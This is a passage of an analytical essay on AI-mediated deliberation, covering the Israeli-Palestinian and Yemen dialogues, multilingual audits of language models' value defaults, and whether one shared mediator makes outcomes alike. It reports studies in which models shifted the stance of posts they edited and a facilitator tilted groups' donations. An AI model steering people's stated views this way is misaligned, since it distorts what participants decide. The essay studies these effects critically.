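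If μ and i(person) are zero and people on the two sides have an f of 0.8 and −0.8, a partisan statement with i = 0.1 and f = 0.9 has predicted votes of 0.82 on one side and −0.62 on the other. A bridging statement with i = 0.6 and f = 0.1 has predicted votes of 0.68 and 0.52. The software estimates all these numbers from the votes. The team selected statements with a high i and an f near zero, and kept every statement that passed either test.

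Next, OpenAI's GPT-4 models, instructed to keep close to the participants' language, listed the separate ideas in the bridging statements and wrote a short, clear version of each. Native speakers compared the drafts with the originals, and representatives of all sides had to consider the result fair. Konya and colleagues say the model reduced this kind of drafting, which can take months of negotiation, to a few hours. The claim is plausible, although they had no comparison.

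Finally, everybody voted on the finished statements by rating each one and ranking the whole set, without any AI or predictions. The team gave the three groups equal weight in the results, regardless of their size. For one of the rankings, the team gave a statement one point for each first place, half a point for each second place and a third of a point for each third place, then averaged the three groups' results.

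About 120 people took part in the joint dialogue and produced five demands to world leaders and five messages to the region's residents. For each item, the table shows the level of agreement in whichever of the three groups agreed least.

| Statement, shortened | Addressed to | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | World leaders | 92% |
| Recognise both sides' trauma | World leaders | 90% |
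| International fund for a comprehensive solution | World leaders | 93% |
| Include civil society in peace talks | World leaders | 94% |
| Global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | World leaders | 93% |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | Residents | 93% |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | Residents | 84% |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | Residents | 92% |
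| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | Residents | 96% |
| Regional coalition against violence and extremism | Residents | 92% |

The ceasefire demand ranked first, scoring 0.88 out of 1, against 0.33 for the next highest. It is also among the most concrete, since a reader can check whether the fighting has stopped and the hostages have returned home. "Promote human dignity", like the shared sentence about *ubuntu*, names a value rather than a rule. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that bridging tends to favour harmless, abstract statements over specific ones.

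The least popular statement suggests that the process did not remove all contentious language. Participants used the word "occupation", and it remained in all three languages, although Konya and colleagues avoid it in their own writing because of its political and legal weight.

### What the final vote could catch

The team took more care over language than most organisers do. Before the separate dialogues, it tested whether the instructions and examples for GPT-4 should be in English or in the participants' language. Native speakers, who didn't know which version had produced which statement, preferred the ones written from Hebrew or Palestinian Arabic instructions in every case. The test was very small, but anyone planning a discussion in Turkish with an English prompt could repeat it in an afternoon.

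In the joint dialogue, participants could use Hebrew, Arabic or English. The team drafted the questions in English, put them through Google Translate and had native speakers correct the result. During the live session, Google Translate also translated every participant's statement into the other two languages, and no human checked these translations before people voted on the statements. The organisers told participants about the machine translation and asked them to write clearly and briefly.

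Those votes decided which statements went forward, so the final vote gave only partial protection against mistranslation. If a mistranslation made an unpopular statement look like common ground, native speakers might notice when they reviewed the draft, and otherwise participants could reject it in the final vote. But if a mistranslation made a popular statement look divisive, as with the roof terraces, the statement never reached GPT-4 and nobody saw it again. The ten published statements can't show how many were lost this way. Bilingual reviewers could find some of them by checking the statements that narrowly missed selection.

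The final versions still differed after human review. In the Arabic text, and in the English letter that the Alliance prepared from the demands, the international fund should lay the foundations for a "comprehensive long-term solution". The published Hebrew version has only the equivalent of "long-term". The omission of "comprehensive" matters because negotiators in this conflict have long argued about whether to settle everything together or bit by bit. Another difference looks more like good translation. The Hebrew ceasefire demand calls the hostages *hatufim* (abducted people), the usual Israeli term, while the Arabic uses the ordinary word for hostages.

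The 84 per cent figure comes from people who already worked for peace and had volunteered to take part, and Konya and colleagues say the results don't represent Israelis or Palestinians in general. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure how much participants would have agreed beforehand. The team also didn't publish separate results for each side, to avoid giving anyone material for stirring up division. The case shows that organisers can get Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders to endorse a common text in three languages during a war, which many had thought unlikely, but not that the process changed anyone's mind or helped participants understand the other side's reasons.

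It is also weaker evidence on scale than it may seem, because an EU citizens' panel has more members and eight times as many languages. Konya and colleagues say that machine translation made the live multilingual dialogue viable. That is probably true for volunteers meeting online during a war on a short timetable, but "viable" here means only that the session took place, since nobody measured how much of it people understood.

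### From Libya to Yemen

The United Nations has used Remesh for peacebuilding since 2020. Konya and colleagues count more than 60 of its collective dialogues, in countries including Yemen, Iraq, Lebanon, Haiti, Bolivia and Bahrain. Some supported official negotiations, as in Libya, where the UN diplomat Stephanie Williams used them during ceasefire talks. The count shows that mediators find the platform useful enough to return to. It doesn't show how well the platform handles the Arabic dialects of Sana'a, Baghdad and Beirut, or whether a result ever led a negotiator to change position.

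A smaller project in Yemen shows the language problem more clearly. CMI, a Finnish peace foundation, had helped representatives of Yemen's major parties agree on a vision of the country in 2040 as a federal democratic republic. Hardly any young people had taken part, although 69 per cent of Yemenis are under 30. CMI therefore asked 150 young Yemenis for their views through a WhatsApp chatbot between January and March 2025. Kufus, an adviser to CMI, describes the project in *AI-Facilitated Youth Consultation in Yemen* (2026).

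The bot presented the vision and asked ten open questions in Yemeni Arabic. People could answer whenever they had a connection, which mattered in a country where networks are damaged and front lines make travel dangerous. About 60 per cent of the answers were voice messages. OpenAI's Whisper model transcribed these, software translated them into English, and a program called Talk to the City sorted the arguments by theme. Each theme in the report linked to what participants had said, so CMI's staff could compare the two.

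The software sometimes confused federalism with decentralisation, and the translation simplified political ideas that have a particular meaning in Yemeni Arabic. The first mistake matters because Yemen's national dialogue of 2013 and 2014 collapsed in disputes that included federalism, so a summary that mixes up the two ideas could misreport what a young person from the south would accept. Staff could correct such errors by hand because 150 people answering ten questions produced only around 1,500 answers. With 150,000 people, they would have had to rely on samples.

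Kufus reports that 77 per cent of participants viewed the vision favourably, many of them conditionally, and that 8.7 per cent were mostly negative. But party officials had nominated the participants, and the parties had helped to write the vision, so the high approval is not surprising. The disagreements are more informative. Participants split almost evenly on whether national reconciliation was still possible, whether foreign involvement helped, and whether democracy or stability should come first.

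During the consultation, each of the young Yemenis spoke to a bot and never read or answered the others. CMI later sent everybody the report and shared the findings with the parties. This may have given participants part of a fair hearing, depending on what the parties did next, but it was not a dialogue among the participants. Polis at least lets people respond to each other by voting.

Critics of these projects worry most about who takes part. Toda Peace Institute's *Deliberative Technologies in Youth Peace Security* (2026) argues that the usual tools for youth participation over-represent people in urban networks, the highly educated and speakers of dominant languages. Kufus concedes similar problems in Yemen, where poor connectivity and the need for digital skills excluded many rural people, and the selection favoured those with party ties. Of these problems, better translation would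 help only with the over-representation of dominant-language speakers.

Konya and colleagues suggest a remedy that would suit both cases. A diverse group of volunteers could write and select the statements online, and interviewers could then hold the final vote with a representative sample by telephone and in person, including in villages and refugee camps. This would again require much of the human labour that the software had saved. But people who never joined the online discussion could reject its results, and they might tell an interviewer who speaks their dialect that a word in the statement is wrong.

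## Audits of the values models bring with them

Human reviewers corrected the software in the Israeli-Palestinian dialogues and in Yemen, but they would not be able to check everything in a much larger discussion, so how a model behaves without correction matters. To study this, researchers give models the questionnaires that social scientists give to people, compare the answers with national averages, and treat the result as a measure of the model's cultural default.

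### One question and two countries

The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries whether actions such as divorce can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). An auditor puts the same question to a model, several times over because the answer may vary, and takes the average. The auditor can then repeat this in other languages, or give the model a national persona with a phrase such as "As a French citizen". (A persona doesn't guarantee a faithful portrait, as the Latin Americans who found a chatbot's version of their views inauthentic could confirm.)

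Some survey questions make little sense for a language model because they depend on personal experience. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) therefore left out questions about happiness and trust in neighbours, and kept those about political, social and ethical values.

Suppose an auditor asks a model about divorce in the languages of two invented countries. Everyone in country A speaks one language, and the model's average answer in that language is 7.5. In country B, interviewers used one language for 75 per cent of the interviews and another for 25 per cent. The model answers 6.0 in the first and 8.0 in the second, so its weighted average for B is 0.75 × 6.0 + 0.25 × 8.0 = 6.5.

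| | Country A | Country B | Distance between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Model's average | 7.5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Gap between model and people | 0.5 | 3.5 | |

The model's answers are much closer to those of people in A than to those of people in B. Its answers change with the language, but the difference between them is only a fifth of the real difference between the two countries.

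With more questions, the auditor squares the difference on each, averages the squares and takes the square root:

distance = √(sum of squared differences / number of questions)

Suppose the second question is about cheating on taxes. People average 2.0 in A and 2.4 in B, and the model averages 1.1 for both. The distance between the two peoples' answers is √((5.0² + 0.4²) / 2), or about 3.5. The distance between the model's two sets of answers is √((1.0² + 0²) / 2), or about 0.7. Nearly all of the lost difference comes from the divorce question.

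A model can match a country's average answer without agreeing with anyone there. If half the country answers 1 and half answers 10, the average is 5.5, which a model can match by always answering 5 or 6. Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), therefore compares how a model spreads its probability over the possible answers with how a country's people spread over them. On the question of whether one would object to homosexual neighbours, the model Johnson tested came closest to Russia and Vietnam and was furthest from the Netherlands, so a model's default need not be Western on every subject.

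### Answers that vary without keeping countries apart

The calculation above follows Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*. They took 13 questions with identical wording in the World Values Survey and the European Values Study and put them to GPT-4o-mini ten times in each language the interviewers had used.

The model's answers varied considerably by language, but the variation did not match the differences between national populations. The match was best for English-speaking and Western European countries. Vicario and his co-authors divide the world into "WEIRD" countries (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and the rest. Differences between these two groups were mostly smaller in the model's answers than in the populations themselves, while differences within each group tended to be slightly larger. The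 pattern also depended on the subject.

| Subject | The model's answers compared with people's |
|---|---|
| Tax cheating, bribes, fare-dodging, false benefit claims | Harsher than most populations, and nearly the same everywhere |
| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Close to WEIRD averages in all languages, so more accepting than people elsewhere |
| Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | More accepting than people outside WEIRD countries, mixed within them |
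| Political violence | Generally more accepting, and more varied between countries |

The second row accounts for most of the convergence. (One passage of the article describes the model as "more restrictive" on this row outside the WEIRD countries, but the article's formula and later discussion imply the opposite.) The last row shows that the model does not always make countries look alike. People nearly everywhere reject political violence, but the model's answers for many countries drifted towards the middle of the scale.

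Part of the convergence is built into the method, because the model has only one set of answers per language. Interviewers used English for 86 per cent of the Kenyan interviews, so the model's figures for Kenya are mostly its figures for Britain. Argentina and Mexico, which share Spanish, get identical figures. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* avoided this problem by choosing languages largely confined to one country, such as Hausa, Burmese and Indonesian. The method doesn't explain all of the convergence, since Vicario and colleagues found answers near the WEIRD range on personal morality across all languages, including those that no WEIRD country uses. It also reflects real use, because the language of an English message doesn't show whether it came from Nairobi or Leeds. The more serious limitation is that the study tested only one small model of the GPT-4 generation.

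It is also unclear whether a mediator's model should match national averages. A model that attributed the average view in Turkey to Emine could misrepresent her as badly as one that attributed Marc's views to her. Parekh's warning against treating one speaker as the voice of a tradition applies here too. The audit is more useful for identifying the subjects on which a model's summaries need closer checking. On this evidence, an organiser should read summaries of a discussion about divorce with more suspicion than summaries of one about tax fraud.

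### Why studies of language disagree

Other researchers have asked whether the language of a question changes a model's answer, and their results seem to conflict. In an early study, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Esin Durmus and colleagues used machine translation to ask a model survey questions in Russian, Chinese and Turkish. According to Lerner and Yvon's summary, the answers stayed Western in every language.

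Two years later, Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025), in *Navigating the Political Compass*, found a strong effect. They gave 15 models the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 statements to place a respondent on two axes, economic (left to right) and social (libertarian to authoritarian), each running from −10 to 10. When they wrote in English and changed the nationality assigned to a model, its positions lay an average of 1.24 points from their centre. When they changed the language, the average distance was 3.15 points.

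Some of that movement may be noise. The translations came from Google Translate, and in Thai every model answered "strongly disagree" to every statement, which a faulty translation explains better than ideology does. A model's answers will also vary more in a language it handles poorly. But the largest models, which presumably handle the languages better, usually moved further than the smallest ones, so poor language ability is unlikely to explain all of the movement.

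Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, avoided machine translation by using questions from the European Values Study that people had translated into eight languages. They also varied details that should make no difference: the order of the five answers, whether they were labelled with letters or numbers, and the last character of the prompt. This gave 120 orders × 8 languages × 2 kinds of label × 3 endings, or 5,760 versions of each question. Of more than 30 openly available models, only seven were consistent enough for the full set of 24 questions. Even the most consistent, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, gave its most common answer to a question only 59 per cent of the time.

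How much the answers depended on language varied by question. All seven models, in all eight languages, mostly rejected favouring men over women for jobs. Answers differed by language on whether work should come before spare time, whether having children is a duty to society, and whether children have a duty to care for ailing parents. On caring for parents, the largest Qwen model mostly agreed in five languages, was neutral in two and disagreed in one, while the large Llama model agreed in all eight. Labat and colleagues suggest that developers train models hard against discriminatory answers, which would make answers uniform on that subject without affecting those on family and work. If this conjecture is right, a model's default would be least stable on the kind of question that Esch and Durban were discussing.

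The choice of questions could therefore produce much of the disagreement by itself. An audit of questions about discrimination would find that language has little effect, while an audit of questions about family duties would find a larger effect. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó) used statements from voting advice applications, which match voters with parties, and found very few differences between five Western European languages.

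The wording of a question can also affect how a model's values appear. A model that tends to say yes will look liberal when asked whether divorce is acceptable and conservative when asked whether it is wrong. If the tendency is stronger in Turkish than in English, the model will look more liberal in Turkish on the first question and more conservative on the second, even though its view of divorce is the same in both languages. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) lists the tendency to say yes among the known distortions in models' survey answers, along with effects of the order and labels of the options. Johnson gives the example of PaLM, a 2022 Google model, which responded differently when asked how important religion was in its life than when asked how unimportant it was.

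Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) ran the best test of how much wording contributes, in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They first gave five models the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass. Then they replaced the Spanish and French with fresh machine translations. Finally, they reworded all three versions by translating them into German and back. The table shows how far some of the models moved on the economic axis when the language changed from English. A plus sign means a move to the right.

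| Model and language | Official version | New translation | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Spanish | +2.1 | +2.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2, French | −1.7 | −1.6 | −3.1 |
| Qwen-2.5, Spanish | 0.0 | +0.6 | −1.5 |

Spanish appears to move GPT-3.5 to the right and leave Qwen unchanged when the official version is used, but to leave GPT-3.5 unchanged and move Qwen to the left when the reworded version is used. Rewording the English questions moved four of the models to the right by between 0.9 and 2.5 points, as much as many of the shifts between languages. Translating into German and back can also change what a statement means, so phrasing alone does not explain all of these differences.

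Language itself does affect the answers. Thirteen of the shifts in the official version were robust, meaning they did not depend on a handful of questions, and twelve of these stayed robust and kept their direction in the new translation. But one wording per language is not enough to measure the size of the effect. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) used eleven phrasings in each of 14 languages, but varied only the request around each statement ("What is your opinion on…", "Give your verdict on…"), not the statement itself. An auditor who varied both could check whether answers differ more between languages than between wordings in the same language.

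### Do defaults differ by developer?

Most of these studies tested models that developers have since replaced. A newer audit, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), asked eight models, two of them Chinese, how they would vote on 48 Swiss ballot questions, posed in German, French, Italian and Romansh.

| Model | Developer | Same answer in all four languages | Share of yes answers, lowest to highest language |
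|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 97.9% | 46–48% |
| Claude | Anthropic | 93.8% | 46–50% |
| Qwen | Alibaba (China) | 83.3% | 45–52% |
| Grok | xAI | 83.3% | 6–17% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek (China) | 81.2% | 54–60% |
| Command A | Cohere | 77.1% | 40–54% |
| Llama | Meta | 58.3% | 54–94% |
| Mistral | Mistral | 50.0% | 17–82% |

Models from different developers clearly differ, but the Chinese models do not form a separate group. Qwen said yes about as often as GPT-5.4 and Claude. The outlier is Grok, an American model that rejected nearly everything. Mistral's results are the most worrying for a multilingual assembly. It said yes to 17 per cent of the questions in German and to 82 per cent of those it answered in Romansh, though it refused to answer 42 per cent of the Romansh questions. If those refusals counted as no, the Romansh figure would be about 48 per cent.

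These figures are better evidence of stability than of values. Two models could each answer yes to half of the ballot questions and still disagree on every one. Swiss ballots are also unlikely to cover the subjects on which a Chinese and an American developer would differ most, such as the status of Taiwan.

The Political Compass results support the same conclusion. In English, the five models that Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested scored between −4.9 and −6.3 on the economic axis, with the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 furthest to the left. That range is narrower than the largest shift caused by rewording. Changing the language from English to Spanish or French also reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs of models. Successive models from one company can differ more than models from rival companies. A change from English to French moved GPT-3.5 to the right by 4.8 points, but it moved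 GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 to the left by 0.9 and 1.7. An organiser who knows which company made a model therefore knows rather little about its default position, and has to check again after every update.

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, uses real conversations instead of a questionnaire. The company sampled 309,815 conversations in which someone asked for help with a subjective matter, spread evenly over three of its models and 20 languages. Claude marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, each response expressed. The analysis adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

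Sonnet 4.6 was warmer and more accommodating, while Opus 4.7 warned of risks and criticised people's work more often. These differences were small compared with those between conversations. The models were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where they praised people's ideas more. In English and Russian, they more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who submit the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality.

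For a mediator, this variation may matter more than a model's position on a political map. In Esch, a facilitator that praised the Arabic speakers and asked the English speakers for evidence would not be questioning both sides equally, even if it had no opinion about the café tables. But the warmth may suit the conventions of Arabic conversation, and Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the variation is desirable. The technology news site The Decoder also cautions that Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under study, assigned the labels, and that Anthropic could not fully rule out that it labels some languages differently.

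### From answering questions to summarising people

Questionnaires elicit a model's own answers, but a mediator has to report what other people think. A well-known early study, "The Ghost in the Machine Has an American Accent" (2022), came closer to that task. Johnson and six co-authors had an early version of GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, summarise texts from several cultures, including laws, speeches and philosophical works. Some summaries altered the values in the original, generally towards American ones, and a few inverted them. The values in United Nations texts, which many governments had negotiated, changed less. Johnson has since re-examined the data and rewritten the study as a thesis chapter.

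The chapter describes its evidence as exploratory. Its examples show that the values can change, but not how often they do. GPT-3 also followed instructions far less reliably than current models do, so a 2026 model may not make the same mistakes.

The contrast with the United Nations texts is still worth testing on newer models. It may arise because diplomats removed any wording that one culture would find strange, or because the model saw these much-quoted documents many times in training. Under either explanation, Emine's story about her father would be at greater risk than a declaration on human rights, because nobody has negotiated its wording or quoted it elsewhere. This would fit Lerner and Yvon's finding that models translate unpredictable speeches worse.

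Together, the two kinds of evidence do not establish that a model with Western survey answers will give summaries a Western slant. Survey answers don't reliably predict what a model writes in its own words. Helwe and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that did not have to pick an option often declined to give an opinion or argued for several. Summarising somebody else's opinion is even less like answering a survey. A person who disapproves of divorce can accurately summarise a speech in favour of it, and a model may be able to do the same. Conversely, a model with perfectly balanced views on café terraces might still leave Emine's story out of its summary.

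Researchers could close the gap by running both tests on the same models. They might collect 200 statements about the care of old people, half for and half against the view that children must look after their parents. Each model would answer the survey question about that duty and then summarise every statement. Readers who don't know which model wrote a summary would judge whether it makes the point as strongly as the original did. If survey answers predict how a model summarises, a model whose answer rejects the duty should weaken the statements for it more than those against it, and a model whose answer accepts the duty should do the opposite. If all the models weaken the same statements, the cause is probably another shared trait, such as a tendency towards mild phrasing. Human summarisers should do the task too, since they also tone statements down.

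Zaghouani argues for targeted tests of this kind because standard multilingual benchmarks were not designed to test whether a model understands a sermon, an indirect reproach or a local political concept. Organisers don't have to wait for researchers to build these tests. Bilingual residents who check sample translations before an assembly could also check summaries of the same remarks for signs that the model regularly softens one side.

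## Would one shared mediator make outcomes alike?

If a model regularly softens one side of a discussion, that is a local problem for a town that uses it. If a hundred towns use the same model, the same side may lose ground in all of them, and their statements may end up more alike than their residents' views. The argument that this will happen runs as follows:

1. Many dialogues use one model.
2. That model has a cultural default.
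3. The default affects what the model translates, selects or drafts.
4. Participants do not fully correct the effect.
5. Outcomes therefore converge for reasons that are not the participants' own.

The evidence for these steps is uneven, and hardly any of it comes from real assemblies.

### One model, or many that behave alike

Computer scientists call reliance on one underlying system "algorithmic monoculture". *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that such reliance can lead to correlated errors, so a mistake in one place recurs in the others.

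Deliberation projects still use different tools. The UK experiments used Chinchilla, the Israeli-Palestinian dialogues used GPT-4, and Polis needs no language model. Institutions seem to be adopting language models quickly. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites an estimate that models had helped to write about 14 per cent of the text of United Nations press releases by late 2024. But organisers may keep choosing different products, and in that case the argument that AI mediation would make outcomes alike holds only if different models behave alike.

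Language models largely favour the same values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person read 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose between answers that reflected different values. If the request came from someone struggling with a loss, for example, one answer might appeal to faith and another to the time that healing takes. Preferences varied widely within every country. The study also gave the same requests to 21 models. In English, almost all the models leaned towards secular values and personal autonomy, a combination that fitted only 41 per cent of people's preferences. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards more traditional answers. GPT-4o classified the models' answers and made some mistakes,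 so the figures are approximate, but the contrast with the human answers is large.

Changing a model's instructions can sometimes remove a default, which makes the default less of a threat. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, used 78 posts about abortion to test X's "Explain this post" feature, in which Grok adds context to a post. Grok's context supported the post's stance more often when the post opposed abortion than when it favoured abortion rights. X gives Grok four guidelines for this task, one of which is to challenge mainstream narratives. When the researchers left that guideline out, the imbalance was no longer statistically significant. An operator could therefore correct a bias for every town at once by deleting a sentence, or introduce one just as easily.

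### A simple model of the pull

A small calculation shows what a shared default could do. It is an illustration and not an estimate of any real effect. Suppose each town's view of the café tables lies on a scale from −1 (none in the evening) to 1 (tables until midnight), and the mediator's default lies on the same scale. The number *w* is the mediator's share of the outcome, after participants have made whatever corrections they make:

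outcome = (1 − *w*) × the town's own position + *w* × the mediator's default

If three towns start at −1, 0 and 1, with a mediator at 0.5 and *w* = 0.3, the town most opposed to the tables ends at 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.55. The other two end at 0.15 and 0.85. The average moves from 0 to 0.15, and the variance, a measure of how much the towns differ, falls to 0.7² = 49 per cent of its original value.

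| Arrangement | Mediators' defaults | Outcomes | Average | Variance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator | none | −1, 0, 1 | 0 | 100% |
| One shared mediator | 0.5 | −0.55, 0.15, 0.85 | 0.15 | 49% |
| A mediator for each town that shares its view | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Three very different mediators, assigned at random | −1, 0, 1 in any order | depend on the draw | 0 | 58% on average |
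| Three similar mediators, assigned at random | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 in any order | depend slightly on the draw | 0.15 | 49% on average |

Even a perfectly neutral mediator would make outcomes more alike. With a default of 0, the average stays where it was, but the variance falls to 49 per cent of its original value because every town moves 30 per cent of the way towards the same point. Giving each town a mediator that agrees with it would preserve all the differences, but such a mediator would never challenge anyone.

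Random assignment helps less than one might expect. When the defaults have no connection with the towns' views, the share of variance left is

(1 − *w*)² + *w*² × (variance of the defaults / variance of the towns)

With defaults as varied as the towns themselves, that gives 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. The extra 9 points come from the mediators, so they reflect the residents' views no more than the shared default did. The advantage of using different mediators is that their unrelated errors partly cancel. Combining a hundred statements therefore gives a better estimate of what the country thinks if they come from a hundred different mediators than if they come from one. That advantage disappears if the mediators all lean the same way, as in the last row.

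Tsirtsis and colleagues use the same formula for a model that edits what people post online, but in their version people also adjust their opinions to the edited posts they read. Suppose everyone gives their original opinion a weight of 20 per cent and other people's edited posts 80 per cent. With the same mediator as before, the average eventually moves by 0.27 instead of 0.15. In simulations on a real Twitter network, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the shift from a single round of editing. Opinions have less time to circulate in an assembly that meets for a few weekends, but the shift could grow in a similar way if towns read each other's mediated statements before writing their own.

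The formula represents an outcome as a single number, but two towns' statements can match in wording, arguments or decisions without matching in the other two.

### The same wording

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) ran the best experiment on wording across cultures, reported in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English, three about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As 65 of them typed, GPT-4o suggested continuations, which they could accept by pressing a key.

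A program scored the similarity of Indian and American texts on the same topic, with 1 as the maximum. The average score rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict the writer's country. Its accuracy was 90.6 per cent without suggestions and 83.5 per cent with them. For the request for leave, which contained no festivals or dishes that could reveal the writer's country, accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent. Always guessing "India" would have been right about 55 per cent of the time.

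The Indian writers moved more towards the Americans' natural style than the Americans did towards theirs, though both shifts were small. One Indian participant, writing about Diwali without suggestions, described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with suggestions, called it a time for "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". The suggestions reduced errors about equally in both countries, so better grammar does not explain the convergence.

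The suggestions had much less effect on what people chose to write about. GPT-4o always suggested Christmas as the first festival, but the share of Indian participants who wrote about Christmas was nearly the same with suggestions (5 of 36) as without (3 of 24). None of them kept the first celebrity it suggested. They apparently rejected wrong subjects but accepted bland phrases, as one would expect of people paying reasonable attention.

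The statistical tests make the result look more certain than it is, since they treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent although only 118 people wrote them. The participants also wrote alone and had no dispute to settle. Still, a translator or drafter has more control over the final text than an autocomplete tool that people can ignore. (They ignored nearly nine suggestions in ten.)

A model's wording matters when it determines what people have agreed to, as it did when a model turned *ubuntu* into "human dignity". A hundred statements in the same tidy style would be dull, but the style alone would not stop people from making their own decisions.

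### The same arguments

A narrower range of arguments would do more harm. If models produce only arguments about noise and trade whenever somebody mentions café tables, every town may end up discussing only those two issues.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models from different developers often give very similar answers to open-ended questions, sometimes sharing whole phrases. In its best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, which the paper described as forming two clusters, one about a river and the other about a weaver.

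Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to the comparison behind this finding. The original paper compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, and almost any writer who stays on topic would look repetitive by that standard. Two answers to the same question can express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and still have a similarity of about 0.7. Between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs exceed 0.8, which the original paper treated as a sign of convergence. But ordinary pairs of answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some of the effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, and a river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them. However, people have compared time to a river since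 antiquity, and nobody had measured how often they do so when asked for a metaphor.

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) gave 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages to 23 openly available models and compared the answers with those of human volunteers.

| Who answered the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Different people | 0.657 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
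| One model, asked repeatedly | 0.857 |

In 12 of the 13 languages, different models' answers were more alike than different people's. In Basque, people's answers were more alike. Each prompt had only about three human answers, written by volunteers who were not representative of the public. The finding about a single model held under several measures of similarity, including a simple comparison of short strings of characters.

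The gap between people and models was also larger in languages that a model translated well. Some of the variety in languages that models translated less well was just incoherent text from the smallest models. Better support for isiZulu or Luxembourgish could therefore let more residents take part but make the model's contributions more uniform.

These tests collect separate answers, while arguments in a deliberation build on each other. Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, had four models debate 71 motions in English, Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese, with eight turns per debate. Another model listed the arguments in every turn, and a program recorded each argument's highest similarity to any earlier argument in the same debate.

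Only Chinese debates were consistently more repetitive than English ones, by about 0.05. For the other four languages, the direction of the difference depended on which program measured it. Much of the Chinese gap may come from the measurement, since it shrank from 0.047 to 0.009 when Lai translated the Chinese debates into English and scored them again. The scores agreed only weakly with human judgements of whether an argument was a repetition, partly because a rebuttal resembles the claim it answers.

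Lai's study concerns repetition within a debate and does not compare separate groups, but it suggests a problem that the simple model leaves out. Towns using the same models in different languages might not get the same range of arguments. As a result, a Chinese-speaking assembly and an English-speaking one could end up further apart for reasons that neither chose.

### The same decisions

A biased discussion may leave a group's decision unchanged, but groups near the dividing line are most at risk of switching sides. In the simple model, a town that starts at −0.1, slightly against the late tables, ends at 0.08, slightly in favour, while a town that starts at −1 still says no.

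Tsirtsis and colleagues found that language models can shift what people say in a consistent direction. They asked nine models from five families to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the original meaning. Google's Gemma 3 made posts more favourable on every topic except atheism, and models from different families mostly shifted posts in similar directions. A general tendency towards positive wording could explain part of this. The posts were also scored by classifiers rather than readers. The shifts correlated moderately (0.41) with the opinions the models gave when asked directly. On atheism, the models' direct answers were favourable but their edits moved posts in the opposite direction, so auditing a model's opinions is not a reliable way to predict how it will edit.

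The closest evidence about decisions comes from *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), in which 879 people, in groups of three, helped to divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. In the larger of two studies, groups talked for five minutes without a facilitator or with one of two facilitators based on Gemini. One summarised the discussion, and the other looked for problems, such as agreement without reasons, and asked questions. Neither significantly increased agreement within the groups, but participants preferred having a facilitator. The Global Fund for Women received 3.8 percentage points less with the summariser and 5.5 points less with the questioner than without one.

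A facilitator that never drafts anything can still affect a decision, but it's less clear that it makes different groups' decisions more alike. The transcripts suggest that the model often repeated one member's unusual proposal and gave it more authority. If these proposals differ from group to group, this could make their decisions less alike. Parisi and colleagues also treat the result for particular charities as exploratory.

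Liapis and Panagopoulos offer a useful way to analyse cases like the representative UK sample, in which separate groups moved in the same direction on several questions. They distinguish between what a machine generates, what people select, what they take up and what persists, and they ask how much would have changed without the machine. A model may offer a hundred towns the same sentence about quiet after ten, but it makes their decisions more alike only if they adopt the sentence and would otherwise have decided differently.

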